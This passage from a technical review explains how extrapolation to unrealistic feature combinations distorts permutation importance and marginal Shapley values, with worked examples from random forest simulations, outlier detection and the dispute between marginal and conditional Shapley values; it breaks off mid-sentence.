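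The theorem takes the estimated coefficients as given, but correlation makes them less precise. In the simulation described next, a correlation of 0.9 roughly doubles the standard error of the affected coefficients, from 0.008 to 0.017. This is still too small to affect the ranking, because the nearest different coefficient is 0.2 away. If the noise were ten times larger, the standard error would be 0.17, and linear models would sometimes rank the features wrongly too. Hooker and colleagues chose a low noise level to make the flexible models' behaviour easier to see.

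### The ten-feature simulation

The simulated response is a weighted sum of ten features plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \varepsilon$$

Each feature is uniform between 0 and 1. All are independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$, which a Gaussian copula links with a correlation of either 0 or 0.9. Each feature therefore has a variance of 1/12, so its correct importance per row is one sixth of its squared coefficient. Rank 1 is the least important feature.

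| Features | Coefficient | Correct importance per row | Correct rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_6$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_7$ | 0.5 | 0.042 | 2 |
| $x_8$ | 0.8 | 0.107 | 3 |
| $x_1$ to $x_5$ | 1 | 0.167 | 4 to 8 (tied) |
| $x_9$ | 1.2 | 0.240 | 9 |
| $x_{10}$ | 1.5 | 0.375 | 10 |

Hooker and colleagues generated datasets of 2,000 rows and fitted a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear model to each. They computed permutation importance on the training data, and also on out-of-bag data for the forests, then averaged the features' ranks over the datasets. The number of datasets is 50 in the text but 10 in the plot's caption, and the 2019 version has the same discrepancy.

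With independent features, all three types of model ranked the features correctly, including the tie between the first five. With a correlation of 0.9, the linear models gave the same ranking, but the forests and networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger one.

Ranks don't show the size of an error, but the coefficients give a lower bound. The correct importance of $x_9$ is 1.44 times that of $x_1$, so whenever $x_1$ ranks above $x_9$, the ratio between their scores is off by a factor of at least 1.44. Hooker and colleagues report ranks so that differences in scale do not affect the results, and note that screening methods often use ranks to keep only the most important features.

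A correlation of 0.9 is high, so they also tested weaker correlations, and they varied the sample size. For these runs they lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8, which should rank both below $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ in importance. They generated 20 datasets for each combination of correlation (0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.35, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9) and sample size (100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000).

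In small samples, any correlation above zero made $x_1$ and $x_2$ look more important than the three features with larger coefficients, especially in the out-of-bag scores. Larger samples removed this error when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, they lowered the average rank of $x_1$ and $x_2$, but never below 5.

The text gives 5 as the correct rank, while the caption gives 4. The coefficients support the caption, because $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_8$ all have a coefficient of 0.8 and share ranks 3, 4 and 5, which average 4. Even if $x_1$ and $x_2$ always ranked above $x_8$, their average rank would be only 4.5. An average of 5 or more means that they still sometimes outranked features with a coefficient of 1, so even the largest samples did not fully correct the ranking.

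Error from regions without data would explain the difference between weak and strong correlation. Shuffling puts about 1% of rows in the corner where $x_1$ is in its top tenth and $x_2$ is in its bottom tenth, whatever the correlation. With a correlation of 0.25, about 19 of 5,000 real rows fall in that corner, so the model has some data there to learn from. With a correlation of 0.9, a sample of 5,000 would almost never contain a row there.

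Extrapolation may not explain the whole shift in the forests' rankings. A forest predicts averages of training responses, so its predictions tend to be too low at the top of a feature's range and too high at the bottom. This flattens its partial dependence curves near the edges. The curve for $x_1$ appeared less flattened when $x_1$ was correlated with $x_2$, while the curves for the independent features were still flattened. Hooker and Mentch mention this reduction in edge bias as one reason both correlated features gain importance. The simulation doesn't show how much of the gain comes from this reduction.

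When the features were correlated, the networks' partial dependence curves varied more across datasets, and some ICE curves differed considerably from the true relationship. The plotted ICE curves were averages over the simulated datasets, so the curves from a single network would be even more erratic.

### Earlier findings

Researchers in bioinformatics had noticed the bias towards correlated features more than a decade earlier, because neighbouring genes and markers are often strongly correlated. In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) simulated a linear response with twelve features. The first four had pairwise correlations of 0.9 and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The next four were independent, with coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0. Because the coefficients match in size, a fair score would rate the two groups equally. Over 500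 runs, permutation scores greatly overstated the importance of the correlated group.

Strobl and colleagues identified two ways that correlation can inflate a feature's permutation importance. When a tree chooses its first split, it compares the features one at a time, so a feature with no effect of its own can look almost as useful as the influential feature it is correlated with. Shuffling a feature then breaks both its link with the response and its link with the other features. They argued that a high score can reflect either link, although only the link with the response is of interest.

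The mechanisms depend on each other. Shuffling a feature the model ignores changes no predictions, however strongly that feature is correlated with the rest. The fourth feature in their simulation, which had a coefficient of 0, could gain importance only because the trees had split on it. This fits Theorem 1, since a linear model that estimates this coefficient as zero gives the feature no importance.

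Strobl and colleagues also found that the overstatement was largest when each split could choose from only a few randomly selected features, which makes trees use correlated substitutes more often.

Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, repeated the simulation with 2,000 rows in each of 500 datasets and confirmed that correlated features received higher scores. They then set all the coefficients to zero while keeping the correlations. The correlated features' scores rose by only about 0.014, which they considered negligible. Correlation therefore raises a feature's score substantially only when the feature is correlated with one that has a real effect.

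Nicodemus and colleagues also questioned whether the higher scores are a bias. The fourth feature has no effect of its own, but its correlation with the response is 0.79 because it is correlated with three features that do have effects. The fifth has a coefficient of −5, but its correlation with the response is only −0.36. Someone who could measure only one of the two would predict better with the fourth. In genetic studies, correlated markers are usually physically close on the genome, so a marker that scores high only because of its correlations can still point to the right region. They conclude that the scores may suit a first screening of the genome but can mislead someone who wants to know which of several correlated features matters.

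Hooker and colleagues also cite *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) as evidence of a bias towards correlated features, but the simulations in that paper used independent features. The importance measures were unreliable because the features differed in their number of categories. The 2008 paper is the better source for correlation. Hooker and colleagues add that Toloşi and Lengauer reported similar patterns in 2011, and that these repeated warnings seem to have done little to reduce the use of the methods.

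In 2019, Hooker and Mentch wrote that they believed they were the first to explicitly attribute the errors in importance scores to extrapolation. The revised version of their paper omits this claim and traces the explanation to a 2007 paper by Hooker, who had analysed permutation importance by splitting a function into the effects of single features, pairs of features and larger groups. The 2007 paper also proposed a version of this split that accounts for where the data lie.

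### Auditing a model or learning about the data

A bank that checks a credit model before using it wants to know how that fixed model behaves, perhaps including for applicants unlike any in the training data. It may not need to know why people default. For this purpose, importance that comes from extrapolation is not a mistake, because if a forest's prediction changes when $x_2$ changes, the forest does use $x_2$, even if the real outcome does not depend on it.

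Hooker and colleagues accept this use, which they call a *model audit*, but their own aim is statistical inference. They treat an importance score as an estimate of what the same calculation would give with the true response function. By that standard, a score that marks an irrelevant feature as important is wrong, even if it describes the forest accurately. They compare this distinction to the one Fisher, Rudin and Dominici draw between *model reliance*, how much one model depends on a feature, and *model class reliance*, the range of that dependence among all models that predict about equally well.

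Given this distinction, the auditor cannot fairly be accused of bias, but may still be unable to answer their question with a permutation score. The score averages over all shuffled rows, so an impossible applicant counts as much as a typical one. The bank cannot tell from a feature's high score whether the feature affects decisions about real applicants or only decisions about combinations of feature values that nobody will submit.

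ICE plots can separate the two cases. Hooker and colleagues drew each curve as a solid line only where $x_1$ was within two standard deviations of its expected value given the other features, so the solid segments show how the model behaves on realistic inputs. They could calculate this range because they had generated the data, whereas an analyst with real data would have to estimate it.

Many people who compute importance scores also use them for inference. Díaz-Uriarte and Alvarez de Andrés, for example, select genes by fitting a series of random forests and dropping the least important genes at each step. In the ten-feature simulation, such a procedure could keep both $x_1$ and $x_2$ while discarding features with larger coefficients. Hooker and colleagues warn that this may leave a set of strongly correlated features that each add little to the others.

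### Later tests and criticisms

Later researchers have mostly accepted the diagnosis and looked for ways to detect or avoid the problem. *TRIP* (2025) presents a test for random forests, based on the distance between an input and the training rows that share its leaf. A large distance indicates that the forest is extrapolating. The test calculates this distance when a feature is shuffled and compares it with the distance for an added feature constructed to be independent of the rest. If the distance for the original feature is significantly larger, its importance score is suspect. The test doesn't require estimating how the features depend on one another, which can be difficult when there are many.

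*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) calls the extrapolation problem well known but criticises a common remedy, shuffling a feature only among rows with similar values of the other features. When there are many other features, few rows are similar in all of them, so the groups of similar rows have to be wide, and shuffling within them can still produce unrealistic rows. Even with narrow enough groups, this remedy can greatly understate the importance of strongly correlated features.

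The ten-feature simulation shows how large this understatement can be. With a correlation of 0.9, $x_1$ varies little once $x_2$ is fixed. If the software draws $x_1$ from its true distribution given $x_2$, the correct importance per row falls from 0.167 to about 0.034, which is below the 0.042 for $x_7$, whose coefficient is half as large. An analyst who wants the ranking to follow the coefficients would find this score misleading too, although it involves no extrapolation.

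Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, used the ten-feature simulation as a test case for three new importance measures that keep the altered rows close to the data. They report that across their experiments these measures identified the important features much better than the unrestricted versions. They also prove that restricted and unrestricted shuffling measure different quantities even when the model predicts perfectly. With squared error, the unrestricted score is zero only if the model does not depend on the feature. The restricted score measures what the feature adds once the others are known, so it can be zero even for a feature the model uses, if the other features completely determine that feature. They include SHAP among the methods exposed to extrapolation because it fills in missing features with the same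 kind of averaging as a partial dependence plot.

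## How extrapolation changes Shapley values

Hooker and colleagues briefly remark that some implementations of Shapley values have the same permutation structure as the methods they criticise and can be similarly misleading. Marginal Shapley values fit this description, because computing them also means running a trained model on hybrid inputs. Bad predictions for these inputs mostly raise the shuffled feature's score in permutation importance, whereas in a Shapley explanation they move credit from some features to others without changing the total.

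### Where hybrid inputs enter the formula

With two features, the marginal Shapley value of feature 1 is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,f(x_1^*, X_2)}_{\text{hybrids}} - \mathbb{E}\,f(X_1, X_2)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[f(x_1^*, x_2^*) - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,f(X_1, x_2^*)}_{\text{hybrids}}\bigr]$$

The unmarked terms are the average prediction and the prediction for the explained instance, which involve only real rows. The marked terms are $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$. Rearranging the formula, and doing the same for feature 2, gives

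$$\phi_1 = \frac{f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}f(X)}{2} + \frac{v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\})}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}f(X)}{2} - \frac{v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\})}{2}$$

Hybrids therefore don't affect the sum of the two shares, but they determine how far the split is from equal. If extrapolation makes $v(\{1\})$ too high by 1, feature 1's share rises by 0.5 and feature 2's falls by 0.5.

In the two-feature experiment described earlier, the true response was $x_1$, and a simplified forest had learned $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. Both functions return 0.9 at $x^* = (0.9, 0.9)$ and average 0.5 over the data. For the true function, $v(\{1\})$ is 0.9 and $v(\{2\})$ is 0.5, so the Shapley values are 0.4 and 0. For the forest, $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$ are both 0.7, so the Shapley values are 0.2 and 0.2. The forest's Shapley values therefore assign half of the credit to $x_2$, which has no effect on the true response.

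With $d$ features there are $2^d$ coalitions, and only the empty one and the full one avoid hybrids. For ten features, that leaves 1,022 of 1,024 values that depend on them. Suppose extrapolation shifts the value of a single coalition $S$ by $\delta$. Following the weights through the Shapley formula, the shares change as follows:

$$\text{known features: } +\frac{\delta}{|S|\binom{d}{|S|}} \text{ each}, \qquad \text{missing features: } -\frac{\delta}{(d-|S|)\binom{d}{|S|}} \text{ each}$$

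The gains and losses again cancel exactly. An error in the value of one medium-sized coalition hardly matters, because with ten features there are 252 coalitions of size five. Extrapolation does more damage when it shifts the values of many coalitions in the same direction, as it will if the model is consistently wrong in one region of the input space.

The Shapley sum includes two of the methods that Hooker and colleagues criticise, partial dependence and shuffling. When feature $j$ arrives first, its contribution is the height of its partial dependence curve at $x_j^*$ minus the average prediction. When it arrives last, its contribution is the prediction minus the average output when the software replaces only $x_j^*$ with values from other rows, as shuffling does. Each of these two contributions has weight $1/d$. The remaining weight goes to coalitions that mix several known features with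 several missing ones.

### Linear and additive models

Correlation has no effect on a linear model's marginal Shapley values, just as it has none on its permutation importance. Adding feature $j$ to a coalition fixes $X_j$ at $x_j^*$ and leaves the average of every other term unchanged, so

$$v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S) = \beta_j x_j^* - \beta_j \mathbb{E}[X_j]$$

This difference is the same for every coalition, so the weights don't matter and $\phi_j = \beta_j(x_j^* - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$. Aas and colleagues derived this formula earlier by assuming independent features, but Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) point out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the marginal version gives the same formula even when features are dependent. *RelShap* (2026) works through an extreme case in which the first feature completely determines the second. The features have means 4.5 and 2.5, and their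 Shapley values are still $\alpha(x_1^* - 4.5)$ and $\beta(x_2^* - 2.5)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the coefficients.

The same argument applies to any model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, $f(x) = \sum_j g_j(x_j)$. The share of feature $j$ is $g_j(x_j^*) - \mathbb{E}[g_j(X_j)]$. Many of the hybrids may be impossible, but each curve is evaluated only at values that occur in the data. So for a fixed model, dependence between features changes the marginal values only if the model contains interactions, where the effect of one feature varies with the value of another.

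The model's functional form therefore matters, but an additive form doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. The simplified forest above is also additive, and its shares correctly describe its formula, but the formula it learned is wrong.

### Models with identical predictions on real data

A single interaction is enough to make the explanation depend on impossible inputs. Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, shows this with the model

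$$f(X) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X_1 + \beta_{12} X_1 X_2$$

where $X_1$ is standard normal and $X_2$ is 1 exactly when $X_1$ is positive, and 0 otherwise. The correlation between them is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80. On real data the model is a *linear spline*, two straight lines that meet at zero, with slope $\beta_1$ on the left and $\beta_1 + \beta_{12}$ on the right. Inputs that combine a negative $X_1$ with $X_2 = 1$, or a positive $X_1$ with $X_2 = 0$, can't occur. If the software draws the two features from different rows, half of the inputs it creates are of these kinds.

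Let $\beta_0 = 0$, $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_{12} = 2$, so the slope is 1 below zero and 3 above it. We explain the instance $(-1, 0)$, for which the prediction is −1. The average prediction is $2\,\mathbb{E}[X_1 X_2] = 2/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.80.

For the impossible inputs, a regression that includes the product $X_1 X_2$ extends both lines past zero, which Rozenfeld calls linear extrapolation. At $(-1, 1)$ it returns $-1 - 2 = -3$. A decision tree might instead split first on $X_2$ and then only on $X_1$, which leads to constant extrapolation. All its training rows with $X_2 = 1$ have positive $X_1$, so at $(-1, 1)$ it returns the prediction of the leaf nearest zero, which is about 0 if the leaves are small. It also returns about 0 for any positive $X_1$ combined with $X_2 = 0$. Rozenfeld adds that a tree might not split on $X_2$ at all, since $X_1$ alone is enough to predict the response.

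If only $X_1$ is known, half of the background rows supply $X_2 = 0$ and half supply $X_2 = 1$:

- The regression averages −1 and −3, which gives −2.
- The tree that splits on $X_2$ averages −1 and 0, which gives −0.50.

If only $X_2 = 0$ is known, $X_1$ varies over its whole range:

- The regression returns $X_1$ itself, with an average of 0.
- The tree returns $X_1$ when it is negative and 0 when it is positive, with an average of $-1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, about −0.40.

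| | Linear extrapolation | Constant extrapolation | Tree without splits on $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$, nothing known | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| $v$, $X_1$ known | −2.00 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| $v$, $X_2$ known | 0.00 | −0.40 | 0.80 |
| $v$, both known | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Share of $X_1$ | −1.90 | −0.95 | −1.80 |
| Share of $X_2$ | 0.10 | −0.85 | 0.00 |

For the regression, $X_1$'s share is $\tfrac12(-2 - 0.80) + \tfrac12(-1 - 0) = -1.90$. For the tree that splits on $X_2$, it is $\tfrac12(-0.50 - 0.80) + \tfrac12(-1 + 0.40) = -0.95$. In every column, the shares add up to −1.80, which is the prediction minus the average.

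The three models agree on every input that can occur, so no test set could distinguish them. Yet $X_2$ slightly raises the prediction in one explanation, strongly lowers it in another and has no effect in the third. In the experiment by Hooker and colleagues, the true response was defined everywhere, which made it possible to identify the wrong explanation. Here, no true response exists at $(-1, 1)$ for comparison. Conditional Shapley values, which never require running a model on inputs that cannot occur, are −1.00 and −0.80 for all three models.

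The difference grows with distance from zero. For an instance with $X_1 = -3$ and $X_2 = 0$, the share of $X_2$ is 1.10 under linear extrapolation and −1.35 under constant extrapolation. Rozenfeld finds it hard to justify that the share of $X_2$ grows when only $X_1$ has changed, and notes that under linear extrapolation the share contains $\beta_{12}$, a coefficient that doesn't affect any real prediction below zero. Someone auditing the formula could reply that the growth is correct because, at $X_1 = -3$, changing $X_2$ from 0 to 1 would lower the regression's output from −3 to −9, even though the input with $X_2 = 1$ can't occur.

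### How far apart the explanations can be

The spline is one case of a more general problem. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) considers $n$ features that depend, almost without noise, on a smaller number $d$ of underlying variables. The features then satisfy $n - d$ equations of the form $g(x) = 0$ on every real row. Adding $g(x)$ to a model's formula changes its output for hybrids but not for real data, so many formulas give the same predictions on real data but different marginal explanations.

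The earlier example with $X_3 = X_1 X_2$ has one such constraint, $x_3 - x_1 x_2 = 0$. For any number $c$, the model

$$f_c(x) = x_3 + c\,(x_3 - x_1 x_2)$$

returns $x_3$ for every real row. At $x^* = (1, 2, 2)$ the prediction is 2 and the average prediction is 0. Working out the coalitions gives marginal shares of $-c$, $-c$ and $2 + 2c$. With $c = 0$ they are 0, 0 and 2. With $c = -1$ they are 1, 1 and 0, and with $c = 10$ they are −10, −10 and 22. There is no limit to how large the shares can become, and the predictions for real data never change.

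Real features rarely satisfy an exact equation, but near-equality has a similar effect. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, take two features that each equal a common standard normal variable plus a little noise, and a third that is independent of both. They compare the models

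$$f_\alpha(x) = (1 + \alpha)x_1 + (1 - \alpha)x_2 + x_3$$

for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the first two features have a correlation of 0.99. The predictions for $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ then typically differ by about 0.14, which is small beside the standard deviation of 2 for $x_1 + x_2$. At $(1, 1, 0)$ both models predict 2. The marginal shares are 1, 1 and 0 for the first and 2, 0 and 0 for the second. Both models are linear, so the difference comes entirely from their coefficients.

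Miroshnikov and colleagues also prove that, for conditional Shapley values, the root-mean-square difference between two models' explanations is never larger than the difference between their predictions on real data. For marginal values, they show that under some forms of strong dependence between features, the difference in explanations can exceed any fixed multiple of the difference in predictions. They point out that this can cause trouble for a company that retrains a model periodically, because the reasons it gives customers may change a lot between versions even when the predictions barely change.

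Shares can also become much larger than the predictions they explain. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the model is $10(x_1 - x_2)$, the model's predictions for real rows have a standard deviation of only 0.14. For the instance (1.00, 1.01) it predicts −0.1, but the marginal shares are 10 and −10.1. These shares describe what would happen if one feature moved to its average while the other stayed in place, a combination that is very unlikely in the data.

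Borgonovo and colleagues found shares like these in the Boston Housing data, which have 506 rows and 13 features. House values are in thousands of dollars and average about 22.5. The model with the best test results, with an $R^2$ of 0.92, was a linear regression that included the products of all pairs of features. These products are interactions, so the formula for linear models does not apply. One house had a market value of 8.8 and a prediction of 6.0, but the share for TAX, the property-tax rate, was 448. Across the dataset, the shares for RAD, a measure of access to highways, were as low as about −400. Borgonovo and colleagues plotted the individual predictions behind the share of 448 and found some near −1,000, which is a house value of about minus one million dollars.

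The same analysis found that extrapolation had little effect on the explanations of a neural network (test $R^2$ of 0.85) and a random forest (0.80). One dataset can't establish which models are safest, but it does show that a good test score doesn't protect explanations from extrapolation, since the regression predicted the real houses in the test set well.

Extrapolation can inflate a feature's Shapley share, shrink it or reverse its sign, depending on what the model predicts where it has no data. Gnasso describes the known effect of marginal sampling as inflating the apparent importance of correlated features. This happened in the housing data, where opposite errors made both shares enormous. In the spline example, however, linear extrapolation reduced the share of $X_2$ to 0.10, while its conditional share was −0.80. Kumar and colleagues warn that someone can also build a model that exploits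 this sensitivity to extrapolation to make its explanations look harmless.

### When the data lie on a thin manifold

If so many models share the same predictions, a marginal explanation may reveal very little about how a model treats real inputs. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) defines when an explanation is *informative*. Suppose someone knows what class of functions a model belongs to and what it predicts for one instance. An explanation is informative if it narrows the functions consistent with this knowledge to a less complex set. The paper uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in a set can match random labels of +1 and −1 on randomly drawn data.

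They apply this to functions on the unit square that are constant within each cell of a $k \times k$ grid and take values between −1 and 1. When data can occur anywhere in the square, marginal Shapley values are informative if the random sample has at least $k^2 - 1$ points. They then put all the data on the diagonal and consider only functions that average zero over the data. Marginal Shapley values are then uninformative for every such function, every instance and every sample size.

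For example, suppose an instance lies on the diagonal of a ten-by-ten grid and has a prediction of 0.2. The value $v(\{1\})$ is the average of the ten cells that share its first coordinate, and $v(\{2\})$ is the average of the ten that share its second. The two sets overlap only in the instance's own cell. The other nine cells in each set contain no data, so their values can be anything between −1 and 1. Feature 1's share can therefore be anything from −0.8 to 1.0, with feature 2 getting the rest of the 0.2. Changing the values in the empty cells doesn't affect any prediction for real data. Conversely, knowing the two shares gives no information about the model's other predictions on the diagonal.

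The comparison between the full square and the diagonal is not perfectly controlled. The proof for the full square derives the average prediction from the shares, which add up to the prediction minus that average. In the diagonal example, the average is already known to be zero. The result also assumes that nothing is known about the empty cells, but a real learning algorithm fills them in systematically. For example, if the model were known to be linear and the instance differed from the average in every feature, the shares would determine all the model's coefficients.

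Günther and colleagues also show that a marginal explanation can be uninformative even when the data fill the whole space. The shares depend only on the average prediction and on the model's output for inputs that have at least one value in common with the explained instance. A decision tree of unlimited depth can put each row of a sample in a tiny leaf that contains none of those inputs, so the explanation doesn't restrict what the tree predicts for the sample. For trees with a fixed maximum depth, the explanation does become informative when the sample is large enough and data can occur everywhere.

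### Wrong explanations of outliers

These mathematical examples don't show how often Shapley values are misleading. To measure that, Frye and colleagues used a task with a known answer, detecting outliers in simulated data. Each dataset had 10,000 points with 20 features. For each normal point, every feature was a noisy reading of a hidden variable that was either 0 or 1. In the 1% of points that were outliers, the first five features were centred on the opposite value. A correct explanation of why a point is an outlier should therefore give the five largest Shapley values to those five features.

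An isolation forest, a common outlier detector made of random trees, was fitted to a separate dataset for each of several noise levels and classified the points with 100% accuracy every time. Even so, a quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, the lowest level, and two thirds were wrong at 0.15. Conditional explanations, computed from the known distribution, had a much lower error rate at every noise level.

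The errors arise because the hybrids are outliers. Suppose a coalition contains eight ordinary features of a point, all close to 0. About half of the background rows have a hidden value of 1, and these rows fill in the other twelve features with values close to 1. The resulting hybrids break the pattern in the data at least as badly as a real outlier does. The forest's outlier score is then already high before any of the first five features joins the coalition, so those features receive less credit than they should. Frye and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the forest's outputs on hybrids and on real data. For coalitions without the first five features, the two sets of outputs had very different distributions.

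The test is strict, since one misplaced feature makes the whole explanation count as wrong, and hybrids are an especially serious problem when the data form two sharply separated clusters. But the detector made no mistakes on the data, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed that most of its explanations were wrong at the highest noise level.

The problem is even more extreme for images. Frye and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits with 98% accuracy and explained its predictions pixel by pixel. Marginal sampling creates hybrids that join some pixels of one digit to the remaining pixels of another. The marginal explanations came mainly from very large coalitions, in which few pixels had changed, because the network could not make sensible predictions for more heavily mixed images. With conditional sampling, the network needed far fewer known pixels to make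 sensible predictions.

### Negative global Shapley values

People often combine the explanations of many predictions into one score per feature. Frye and colleagues define a *global Shapley value* as

$$\Phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\bigl[\phi_i \text{ for } f_y(x)\bigr]$$

where $f_y(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class $y$. The global values add up to the average of that probability minus what it would be if labels and inputs were matched at random. This makes it natural to read $\Phi_i$ as the part of the model's accuracy that comes from feature $i$. A negative value would then mean that the feature makes the model worse.

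A decision tree fitted to synthetic data with two binary features and a binary label reproduced the true probabilities exactly. The features can be thought of as the severity of a disease and the intensity of treatment, and the label as death. Severely ill patients receive more treatment, so more treatment is associated with higher mortality, even though it slightly lowers the risk among equally ill patients. The conditional global Shapley values were positive for both features, but the marginal value for treatment was negative.

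The effect appears in a made-up example where half of the patients are severely ill. In this example, 90% of the severely ill patients and 10% of the others receive intensive treatment.

| | Standard treatment | Intensive treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death, mild illness | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Risk of death, severe illness | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Intensive treatment lowers the risk by 0.1 in both groups, so its marginal share of the predicted risk is −0.05 for patients who receive it and +0.05 for those who don't. But 73% of patients with intensive treatment die, because most of them are severely ill. For those who die, the share lowers the probability of the correct answer by 0.05, and for the other 27% it raises that probability by 0.05, so the average is $0.73 \times (-0.05) + 0.27 \times 0.05 = -0.023$. The average for patients without intensive treatment is the same. The global marginal values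 are 0.217 for severity and −0.023 for treatment, compared with conditional values of 0.140 and 0.054. Each pair adds up to 0.194, the difference between the model's average probability for the correct answer, 0.694, and the 0.5 expected by chance.

The model does not extrapolate in this example. All four combinations occur, and the model is exactly right about each of them. Frye and colleagues attribute the negative value to the excessive weight that the marginal version gives to rare combinations, such as a patient with mild illness and intensive treatment who dies. Hooker and colleagues call this effect inescapable. The share of −0.05 also fairly describes how treatment changes the predicted risk when severity stays fixed, but the global value cannot be read as a contribution to accuracy.

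Frye and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on abalone, a type of shellfish. They trained a neural network with 100 hidden units to predict from eight physical features whether an animal was older than the median age. It was right for 78% of the test set. The features include four weights and three lengths, all closely related. One feature received a large negative marginal value, which is unlikely to be sampling noise because the calculation used a million random draws. The conditional values were positive under both estimation methods.

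The abalone result may have arisen because the network predicted age poorly for animals with impossible proportions, or because it learned a real reversal like the one for treatment. In such a reversal, a measurement that rises with age would indicate a younger animal when the other measurements are held fixed. Frye and colleagues don't determine which explanation is correct. Since animals with those proportions don't exist, the network's predictions for them can't be checked against real ages.

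## The dispute between marginal and conditional Shapley values

Conditional Shapley values avoid impossible inputs, but they can give credit to a feature the model never uses. Since 2019, researchers have disagreed about whether this is worse than relying on a model's output for impossible inputs.

### Credit for unused features

Suppose the model is $f(x) = x_1$, both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and the explained instance is $x^* = (1, 1)$. The marginal and conditional versions differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. In that case, the average of $x_1$ is 0 under the marginal version and 0.9 under the conditional one.

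| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| $v$, nothing known | 0 | 0 |
| $v$, $x_1$ known | 1 | 1 |
| $v$, $x_2$ known | 0 | 0.9 |
| $v$, both known | 1 | 1 |
| Share of $x_1$ | 1 | 0.55 |
| Share of $x_2$ | 0 | 0.45 |

Adding $x_2$ first raises the expected prediction from 0 to 0.9, and adding it second changes nothing, so its conditional Shapley value is the average, 0.45. Computing the marginal Shapley value means running the model on many unlikely feature combinations, but this does no harm here because the model is linear.

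Conditional shares can be nonzero even when the prediction is average. At $x^* = (0, 1)$, the prediction is 0 and $x_1$ is at its mean, but the conditional shares are −0.45 and 0.45.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a simpler example with the same model. The two features are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The marginal share of $x_2$ is always 0, but its conditional share is 0.25 when both features are 1 and −0.25 when both are 0.

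Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, derive a general formula for two features. If the model is $g(x_1)$, the conditional share of the unused feature is

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g(X_1) \mid X_2 = x_2^*] - \mathbb{E}[g(X_1)]\bigr)$$

This is half the difference between the average prediction for rows with that value of $x_2$ and the average for all rows, so its sign depends on the data. If the correlation in the first example were −0.9, the share of $x_2$ would be −0.45, even though the model would be the same.

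None of this violates the dummy property, which applies to the value function. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue that the property should apply to the model instead, so that a feature gets zero if changing it never changes the output. Of the two, only marginal values meet this requirement. Sundararajan and Najmi tested this on data from 442 diabetes patients with a lasso regression, a linear model that sets the coefficients of less useful features to exactly zero. Seven of the ten features had a coefficient of zero, but conditional values still gave them credit.

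*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) gives an example in which the choice between the two versions could matter in a discrimination case. A moving company's model recommends every male applicant and no female applicant. Men who lift well make up 50% of the applicants, men who don't make up 40%, and women who don't make up 10%. For a man who lifts well, the prediction is 1, and the average prediction is 0.9. The marginal version attributes the whole difference of 0.1 to sex. The conditional version attributes 0.05 to sex and 0.05 to lifting ability, because every good lifter in the data is a man. Someone who read the conditional values as a description of the model would wrongly think that it uses lifting ability.

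Conditioning can also give surprising results for features that the model does use. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the model $100x + y$ and three equally common rows, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising $y$ from 0 to 1 while $x$ stays at 1 raises the prediction from 100 to 101. But the conditional Shapley value of $y$ falls from 16.1 to −7.9, because $y = 0$ occurs only in a row with a high prediction. A reader could wrongly conclude that raising $y$ lowers the model's prediction.

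### Adding a copy of a feature

Conditional shares also depend on which columns are in the table, even if the extra columns contain no new information. Kumar and colleagues show this with two features, A and B, and an exact copy of B called C. Let $\Delta(i, S)$ be the amount that feature $i$ adds to coalition $S$. Without the copy, the shares are

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\Delta(A, \emptyset) + \tfrac12\Delta(A, B), \qquad \phi_B = \tfrac12\Delta(B, \emptyset) + \tfrac12\Delta(B, A)$$

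With the copy, there are six possible orders of arrival. Feature A arrives first in two of them. In the other four, B or C is already there, and it makes no difference which, because each reveals the other. Feature B adds something only if it arrives before C. It comes first in two orders, and in one order it comes after A but before C. The shares become

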